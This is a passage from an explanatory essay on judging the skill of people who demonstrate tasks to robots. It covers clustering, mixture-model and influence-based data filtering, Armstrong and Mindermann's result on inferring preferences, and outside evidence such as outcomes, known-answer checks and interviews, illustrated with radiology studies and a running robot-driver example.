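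The clips had changed, but the users' goals had not. Whether a minority is visible can therefore depend on whether the recorded situations force a choice between the goals. Three drivers who prefer the right will look like everyone else in a dataset of empty corridors. For the same reason, finding a single group in a dataset doesn't show that its members would still agree in new situations.

Chhan and colleagues automated the search for groups among 150 simulated users, split 110 to 40. They fitted bell curves to the users' weights and used a standard statistical criterion to choose the number of curves. The result was two curves after 25,000 steps and one after 100,000. Where there were two, they ran SML again within each group. The minority's new labels were wrong on about 1% of pairs, judged by the minority's own goal, and the majority's were wrong on none. A robot trained on the minority's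 labels could therefore learn almost exactly what the minority wanted.

That is a good result for a method that starts with only the users' choices. However, the users were all simulated, and each had to judge every pair, whereas large datasets usually have only a few judgments on each pair. Chhan and colleagues also set out to distinguish minority feedback from noisy feedback, but the crowds in this experiment contained two groups with clear goals and no separate group that answered at random. Because the method sorted users by a single weight, 40 careless users with weights near zero might also have formed a group. Running SML inside such a group would still produce labels, so one would first have to check whether its members agreed with each other.

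### Shared mistakes

Agreement within a group can't rule out a shared mistake, as with the thirty workers who misunderstood their instructions. The three drivers' match rates would be the same whether they go the other way at 50 obstacles to leave room for pedestrians or because all three learned from an old map that marks the wrong side as blocked.

Romney and colleagues found a shared mistake in their own data. One of the 40 statements falsely named Burton as the star of *Spartacus*. Most of the students thought it was true, and it was the only question the method got wrong when it used all 41 students' answers. The researchers write that "we can never guard against such errors completely." In the Guatemalan data, 17 of the 24 people classed polio as not contagious, which is medically wrong. An anthropologist studying what people in the town believe would record that answer as correct,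 while a doctor would record it as a misconception. The pattern of answers gives no reason to prefer one reading over the other.

The majority made the mistake in the *Spartacus* case, and the same reasoning applies to a group of any size. A method that has found two groups still needs a way to decide whether one of them is wrong, and if so, which.

LEOS-IL, the method in which Pan and colleagues model every demonstrator as a mixture of one good and one bad pattern of behavior, makes this need explicit. In its first stage it alternates between two steps:

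1. It trains a neural network to guess which demonstrator each recorded action came from. The network does this by sorting actions into the two patterns and using the current estimate of how much of each pattern every demonstrator contributes.
2. It counts the share of each demonstrator's actions that now fall into the good pattern, and takes that share as the demonstrator's new skill estimate.

Suppose one demonstrator uses pattern A 90% of the time and pattern B 10%, and a second does the reverse. An action that appears nine times as often in the first person's recordings probably belongs to pattern A. Sorting actions this way works even if both patterns are highly regular. ILEED performs poorly in that case because it models poor behavior as random. But the sorting doesn't show which pattern is good, because the recordings are equally probable whether A is good and the skill estimates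 are 0.9 and 0.1, or B is good and they are 0.1 and 0.9.

LEOS-IL starts from random skill estimates, so it can end up with good and bad swapped. To catch this, Pan and colleagues pick five recorded actions and ask an expert whether the labels are right. If the answers show the labels are swapped, the system reverses all of them. One question worked about as well as five.

Asking the expert is an easy way to find out which pattern is poor driving, but only if one of them really is. If the two patterns are passing on the left and passing on the right, LEOS-IL still has to treat one of them as poor driving, even if the expert approves of both.

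### How well LEOS-IL worked

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. A fully trained program supplied the good actions and a half-trained one the bad actions. Six demonstrators mixed the two, with the share of good actions ranging from 10% to 90%. With a four-legged robot called Ant, the method's first stage sorted 99.9% of the actions correctly. When demonstrators differ this much, the method can separate two regular patterns using behavior alone.

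The gap in the final rewards is also large.

| Program | Reward on Ant |
|---|---|
| Fully trained program that supplied the good actions | 6,766 |
| LEOS-IL | 6,085 |
| WGAIL, which practices and reweights the demonstrations | 1,744 |
| ILEED | 1,428 |
| Behavioral cloning | 1,342 |
| Half-trained program that supplied the bad actions | 1,266 |

ILEED did little better than the program that supplied the bad actions. Some of LEOS-IL's lead over ILEED must come from practicing in the simulator, since ILEED learns only from the recordings. During practice, LEOS-IL earns a higher reward for actions that resemble the good pattern, and it can learn to recover from situations that the demonstrators never got into.

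Practice can't explain all of the difference, since WGAIL also practices and scored only 1,744. Another practicing method scored 5,660 when the researchers gave it only the good actions and 1,387 when they gave it all the actions, so sorting them correctly evidently matters a lot. A fairer test of the skill estimates would give ILEED and LEOS-IL the same amount of practice, or none.

During practice, LEOS-IL keeps a set of the actions it rates best. The researchers gave it another advantage by setting the size of that set to the true share of good actions, 50%, which someone with real recordings wouldn't know. With the size set to 60% instead, the reward on Ant fell to 3,641.

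The sorting was also much less reliable when all six demonstrators were poor, with only 5% to 15% of each one's actions being good. On Ant, only 52% of the actions that the first stage labeled good were actually good. Practice and relabeling raised that share to 98%, so in this harder case LEOS-IL needed more than the recorded behavior to tell the patterns apart.

### Why more behavior may not help

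In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no number of recordings can replace the expert unless the learner makes assumptions that the recordings cannot supply. They divide an explanation of someone's behavior into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns those wants into actions, including all their biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the actions.

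Any reward function can explain any behavior if the planner is free to vary. Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that always fit:

- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and chooses perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always makes the worst possible choice.
- The person wants nothing in particular, and acts as they do regardless.

A driver who always goes right could like the right, hate the right and get it wrong every time, or simply have a habit. All three explanations predict the same recordings. The proof assumes the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data of the same kind cannot help. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, it can't rule out a reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any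 policy could lose.

The second explanation sounds absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. The main result of the paper is that simplicity does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits must generate the person's behavior, and getting from the explanation to the behavior takes only a short extra instruction. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself.
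2. Each of the three explanations above needs only the behavior and another short instruction, such as "reward whatever the person does." They are therefore among the simplest explanations possible.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. A sensible account of what someone wants is therefore about as simple as the account in which they want the reverse.

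These steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is longer than the three trivial ones because it would have to specify the strength of every human bias. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. Anchoring seems to affect people more with chocolate than with wine.

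The swap of good and bad in LEOS-IL and the reversed sign in SML are small instances of the third step. Those methods resolve the ambiguity by asking an expert or by assuming that most predictors beat chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting sensibly.

People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and usually do it well enough. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, and they hope that a few modest ones, combined with plenty of data, will be enough. They call one early attempt promising. In it, the learner first assumes that people make roughly sensible but noisy choices, then adapts to someone who makes systematic errors.

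I find the reply convincing for many practical cases. Suppose the learner assumes that nobody wants to crash, and that a person who confuses left and right does so everywhere. The three drivers meet an obstacle with the right side blocked, and all three go left without trouble. Under those assumptions, they do not confuse the two sides, and they do not choose the right side out of blind habit. The theorem still allows both explanations, but few people would take them seriously.

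People don't always share assumptions about what is rational, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A learner that takes its idea of sensible behavior from the majority may therefore count a minority's reasonable choices as errors before it looks at any recordings.

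Modest assumptions are also not enough to distinguish a driver who goes right to leave room for pedestrians from one who goes right in the false belief that the floor on the left is slippery. Neither driver wants to crash or confuses left with right.

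## What evidence from outside the demonstrations can settle

Someone could distinguish the driver who leaves room for pedestrians from the one with a false belief about the floor without using the recordings, by asking both why they go right and then checking the floor. Other outside evidence includes later outcomes, questions with known answers, repeated trials and records of circumstances that the data left out. Each helps with a different question, and whoever designs the test can reintroduce the majority's standard.

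### Telling skill from caution

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used outcomes to separate two reasons why doctors disagree. They studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The radiologists with high rates might be more cautious or worse at reading X-rays.

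Two features of the setting help to tell which. Patients usually get whichever radiologist is on call, so the radiologists at a hospital see roughly the same mix of patients. Missed pneumonia also tends to be discovered later. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within ten days. Their main sample had about 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

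Suppose three radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed | Cases missed | Cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 120 | 5 | 45 | 75 |
| C | 120 | 15 | 35 | 85 |

B could be as skilled as A but more cautious. A difference in caution can't explain C's results, because C diagnoses more patients than A but also misses more cases, and a radiologist who becomes more willing to diagnose should miss fewer. This comparison needs only the numbers of diagnoses and misses, not the number of false alarms, which nobody can count because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia once they have taken antibiotics.

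In the real data, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also missed more cases on average, so they can't all have had the same skill. Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which radiologists differ both in skill and in how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. The average radiologist acted as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies diagnosing anyone with more than about a 13% chance of pneumonia. In simulations, giving all radiologists the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving them the same preferences reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates.

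A hospital might respond to such variation with a guideline that sets one threshold for everyone. In the model, this reduced false alarms but caused more misses, and the extra misses outweighed the benefit. Because misses are so harmful, a radiologist who reads X-rays less accurately has good reason to diagnose more patients. Combining the readings of two radiologists instead closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, assuming their errors are independent.

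This approach needs near-random assignment and a great many cases. Even then, what looks like a preference in the model could be a radiologist's mistaken belief about their own skill. The finding that a uniform threshold does harm also depends on how much weight a miss is given. Chan and colleagues used a weight of 6.71 because it was the radiologists' own average, so they judged the policy by the profession's usual standard.

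When the true answers are known, the comparison is simpler. *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* reports how well three radiologists detected tuberculosis. The one with 8 years of experience caught 73% of cases and correctly cleared 82% of the other patients. The one with 15 years did worse on both measures, with 69% and 74%, although the difference in cases caught was only two patients. The one with 22 years caught 84% but cleared only 63%. Whether the third radiologist did better than the first depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which the test results don't measure.

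### Judging demonstrations by the robot's success

Roboticists can also measure outcomes, by training a robot on the demonstrations and counting how often it succeeds. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, do this with a method called Demo-SCORE. Every demonstration in their data completes the task, so the question is which ones the robot can copy reliably. The method has four steps:

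1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run the robot with versions of the policy saved at several points during training, and label each run a success or a failure.
3. Train small neural networks to predict success from the robot's position at each moment, and keep the one that best predicts runs from a version it was not trained on.
4. Use that network to score every moment of every demonstration, average the scores, and drop the demonstrations that fall below a threshold.

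On a simulated task with a square peg, Demo-SCORE raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. The rate still reached 92.0% when the networks were trained on only ten runs from each version. On four tasks with real robot arms, success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points.

CUPID, the method by Agia and colleagues that favored lifting the recycling bin over sliding it, instead estimates how each demonstration affected the robot's results:

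influence = average over test runs of (result × how much the demonstration raised the probability of the robot's actions in that run)

Each run counts as +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, so a demonstration loses points for making the actions in a failed run more likely. CUPID could therefore work on the bin task, where the first policy failed every time. Agia and colleagues could not use Demo-SCORE there because it needs some successes to learn from.

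CUPID also helped when the robot had learned a misleading cue. In demonstrations of taking a book off a shelf, the horizontal pull appeared more often with a white background. The robot learned to pull horizontally whenever it saw white, even with another book stacked on top, and succeeded only 44% of the time. When trained on demonstrations filtered with CUPID, it succeeded 84% of the time.

The bin result shows how outcomes can reveal that a minority strategy is good. But sliding looked worse in the test runs only because the researchers had shifted the weight inside the bin beforehand, so the choice of test conditions affects which strategy looks skilled.

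A single CUPID score is not a reliable measure of someone's skill, though. Xu and colleagues ran their own version on the nut-placing task with three separately trained policies. The three rankings of the same demonstrations correlated at only 0.16 to 0.31, and producing them took 36 hours on a graphics processor. Measured success can also vary with the evaluation procedure. Dropping the longest quarter of the demonstrations raised the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7% under one procedure, but lowered it from 80.5% to 79.5% under another that changed the number of test runs, among other things.

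Several methods from 2026 build on influence. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts CUPID's principle to a large model that controls robots from images and language, and still counts each run as +1 or −1. Others replace the test runs with examples of good behavior. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) measures how much each recorded action improves the policy's predictions on a validation set, and scores the action by its largest effect on any single example. A few examples of passing on the right might therefore be enough to protect that strategy, but only if someone includes them in the validation set.

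*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PICKER, a method that chooses data without test runs or extra training. It uses the errors an already trained policy makes on a few target demonstrations to select other recordings on which the policy makes similar errors in similar situations. In one benchmark, selection took about 2 minutes per task, compared with 13 to 505 minutes for three methods that train on the candidate recordings first. The resulting policy succeeded 35.3% of the time, versus 30.9% with a random selection of the same size.

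However, whoever picks the target demonstrations decides in advance which side PICKER treats as correct. If all the targets went left, PICKER would reject the three drivers who go right. Suppose the policy steers straight at the obstacle. Its error on the targets points left and its error on the three drivers' recordings points right, so those drivers' scores are negative.

### Good strategies that robots copy badly

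A robot's success rate depends on both the demonstrations and the learner. Demo-SCORE tended to remove demonstrations of approaching a strawberry from above and of gripping a marker by the edge of its cap. People had succeeded with both methods, but the robot could not do so reliably. Removing these demonstrations makes sense if the aim is a robot that works, but the robot's failures don't show that the demonstrators lacked skill.

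Chen and colleagues say that a strategy may also fail because the data contain too few examples of it. If only three of ten drivers go right around an obstacle, the robot gets less practice on that side and may hit the obstacle more often there, so the filter could discard those recordings. The size of the majority then affects which recordings are kept, even though nobody has measured agreement.

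Sometimes the problem is how people demonstrate a strategy. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, trained policies on scripted demonstrations that all succeeded. When the path, grip angle and timing were consistent, the robot grasped the object 87.5% of the time. Varying only the path lowered the success rate to 10%, and varying only the grip angle or only the timing lowered it to 2.5%.

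Sun and colleagues also trained ten novices to demonstrate more consistently, while ten others practiced without guidance. Two months later, all twenty taught a robot to reach past an obstacle, recording 30 demonstrations on the left and 30 on the right. Robots taught by either group used both routes, but they succeeded 48.5% of the time with the trained group's demonstrations and 24.5% with the untrained group's. Low success on the right might therefore be a reason to train the three drivers and ask them for more recordings, instead of deleting the ones they made.

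The ranking of demonstrations can also depend on what the robot observes. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), novices controlled a simulated robot hand while seeing it displayed in one of three ways. One group saw points on the fingers and joints, with the thumb and index finger emphasized. Their demonstrations produced the worst of the three policies (46.3% success) when the robot observed the whole scene in 3D, but the best (57.3%) when it observed points on the hand and the object. Both comparisons used the same people and recordings, so the change in ranking can't be due to the novices' skill.

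### When both strategies succeed

Success rates cannot choose between strategies that both work. Suppose the robot copies the ten drivers by going left with a probability of 70%, and all 100 test runs succeed. If choosing a side is the only decision, CUPID's formula gives the left-hand demonstrations a score proportional to

runs on the left − 0.7 × 100

The robot will rarely go left exactly 70 times. If it goes left 75 times, the left-hand demonstrations get positive scores and the right-hand ones negative scores. If it goes left 65 times, the signs reverse. This error shrinks relative to the number of runs as testing continues, but the user sets how many demonstrations the filter removes, and it will remove that many even if none is harmful.

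A success label also leaves out much of what people care about. One driver may go right because the turn is gentler for a passenger, another to keep farther from a glass door, and a third to let pedestrians pass, but all three runs get the same label, +1. If going left avoids collisions 99% of the time and going right 98%, the filter will eventually favor going left, regardless of comfort, caution or courtesy. Engineers could measure jolts or ask pedestrians for ratings, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give these measures relative to collisions.

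### Questions with known answers

A more direct way to detect carelessness is to include cases with a known answer. For the drivers, these could be obstacles with one side blocked. A driver who picks sides without looking has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the open side at all ten such obstacles. A driver who pays attention should choose the open side every time, even one who normally prefers the side that is blocked.

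The test works because every reasonable strategy gives the same answer. The hidden clear cases in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study of sexist comments had the same purpose. Someone has to find or build such cases, and answering them takes people's time. They also show little about skill on difficult cases, where competent people may disagree.

If the answer key contains cases on which competent people differ, the test measures agreement with whoever wrote the key. *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?* compared ten clinicians' assessments of 128 scans with a radiologist's and found that they matched 78% of the time. A correct assessment that differed from the radiologist's would have counted as an error.

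An answer key based on a group's consensus still depends on who is in the group. In the chest X-ray study *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, residents suspected right-sided pneumonia significantly more often than board-certified radiologists did. A key based on the residents' consensus would therefore differ from one based on the specialists', and adding more residents would not remove the difference. The expert who checks five actions for LEOS-IL has the same power on a smaller scale, since that person's idea of good driving determines which pattern the system copies.

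### Repeating the same situation

Repeated trials show how much a person's choices vary under the same conditions. Chan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that radiologists' pneumonia diagnoses vary even when the same radiologist rereads the same X-ray. Differences in patients or preferences can't easily explain that variation.

A fair test of the robot drivers' consistency would repeat the same obstacle, load, floor and instructions. Someone who picks sides at random has a 1 in 512 chance of taking the same side ten times in a row, so consistent choices are evidence against random carelessness, though not against a consistent mistake. Inconsistent choices are harder to interpret, because a driver who deliberately flips a coin looks the same as a careless one.

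Making conditions identical is also difficult. Yamaguchi and colleagues had each participant put a mug in a box 100 times and measured how much features such as path length varied. The mug started in a random position each time, so some of the variation came from its position. Varying the position is useful for training a robot that must handle different positions, but it makes the variation a less direct measure of the person's consistency.

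The experimenter has to decide what to hold fixed. If the seven drivers who go left don't care about the load, an experimenter who consults only them may let it change between trials, and the driver who responds to the load will then look erratic. But if the experimenter used the same sturdy load in all ten runs, this driver would look exactly like the majority.

### Recording what was missing

An experimenter who suspects that the load matters can record it. The driver who goes right exactly when the load is fragile then no longer looks careless, and no one has to decide whether fragile loads should go on the right.

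Recording everything would make false explanations easy to find. Suppose a careless driver goes left five times and right five times, and the experimenter records 200 unrelated yes-or-no facts about each run, each true half the time. The chance that at least one of them perfectly separates the left runs from the right runs is about 32%. An explanation found this way should raise a skill estimate only if it also predicts the driver's choices in new runs.

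Professionals often use information that a dataset might leave out. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which contextual information improved radiologists' performance. If a scoring system has only the images, a radiologist's good use of context could look like unexplained variation.

Researchers can also limit what the demonstrator sees instead of recording more. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), policies did much better when the human operator saw only the view from the robot's own camera, and so couldn't respond to things the robot couldn't see. The paper acknowledges that the operator may make worse decisions this way. For example, a driver who can't see the load will no longer choose sides based on it, but will also stop protecting the glassware.

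Recording the load can correct the driver's skill estimate, but the robot can copy the behavior only if it can also detect fragile loads while it is working. Someone also has to choose what to record, and if that person asks only about what most drivers care about, the data will still leave out the minority's reasons.

### Asking people what they were trying to do

The most direct evidence about a person's target is their own account. In interviews for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, one clinician said they often treat patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia." This remark suggests caution, which Chan and colleagues needed a model and millions of X-rays to estimate. But it doesn't show how cautious the clinician is or how accurately they judge the risk.

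Asking demonstrators about their choices can also help separate β from taste. A driver who says the two sides are about equally good probably has weak preferences, whereas one who says the left is much better but keeps going right may be choosing imprecisely. However, interviews take time, and people may invent a reason afterwards. They may also change their answers if they know a good reason will raise their score. It is therefore better to ask before showing people their scores, and then test whether the stated reason predicts what they do next.

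The wording of the questions also matters. Asking drivers "Why did you go the wrong way?" presupposes the majority's standard, and so does giving them a list of answers that names only speed and safety. A driver who was thinking of pedestrians would have to choose "other" or give a false reason. An open question avoids this, but someone still has to sort the answers into acceptable aims and mistakes.

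### What the tests would show about the three drivers

In the earlier example, ten drivers each have one recorded run, seven on the left and three on the right. Suppose both sides are equally safe and the robot copies them equally well. The three drivers who went right might be careless and have picked that side by chance. They might be skilled but trying to keep the left clear for pedestrians. Or they might go right only with fragile loads, and have been carrying glassware that day.

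| Evidence | Careless | Keeping the left clear | Responding to the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions when the robot goes right | Same as on the left | Same as on the left | Same as on the left |
| Ten obstacles with the right side blocked | Chooses the blocked side about 5 times | Goes left every time | Goes left every time |
| Twenty identical runs with a fragile load | About 10 on the right | 20 on the right | 20 on the right |
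| Twenty identical runs with a sturdy load | About 10 on the right | 20 on the right | None on the right |
| Load added to the original recordings | Could be either | Could be either | Fragile |
| Asking why they went right | No reason, or an invented one | Mentions pedestrians | Mentions the load and the uneven floor |

The collision count would be the most useful evidence if one side were dangerous, but it can't distinguish between the three explanations. The blocked obstacles can show carelessness but not what the drivers were trying to do. Adding the load to the original recordings gives only a hint. If 30% of all loads are fragile, the chance that all three drivers were carrying fragile loads by coincidence is 2.7%.

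Asking the driver is probably the easiest way to find an explanation, which the repeated runs can then test. If the driver gives the load as the reason for the route, replacing the glassware with something sturdy should change the route. If it does, someone can inspect the floor on the left. If the floor is even, the driver is choosing carefully but from a false belief, and correcting that belief makes more sense than discarding the driver's other recordings.

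The tests need a separate result for each driver. Suppose one of the three is careless, one is keeping the left clear and one is responding to the load, and each makes 20 runs with a sturdy load. The careless driver goes right about 10 times, the one keeping the left clear goes right all 20 times, and the one responding to the load never goes right. Together they go right in about 30 of 60 runs, the same total expected from three careless drivers.
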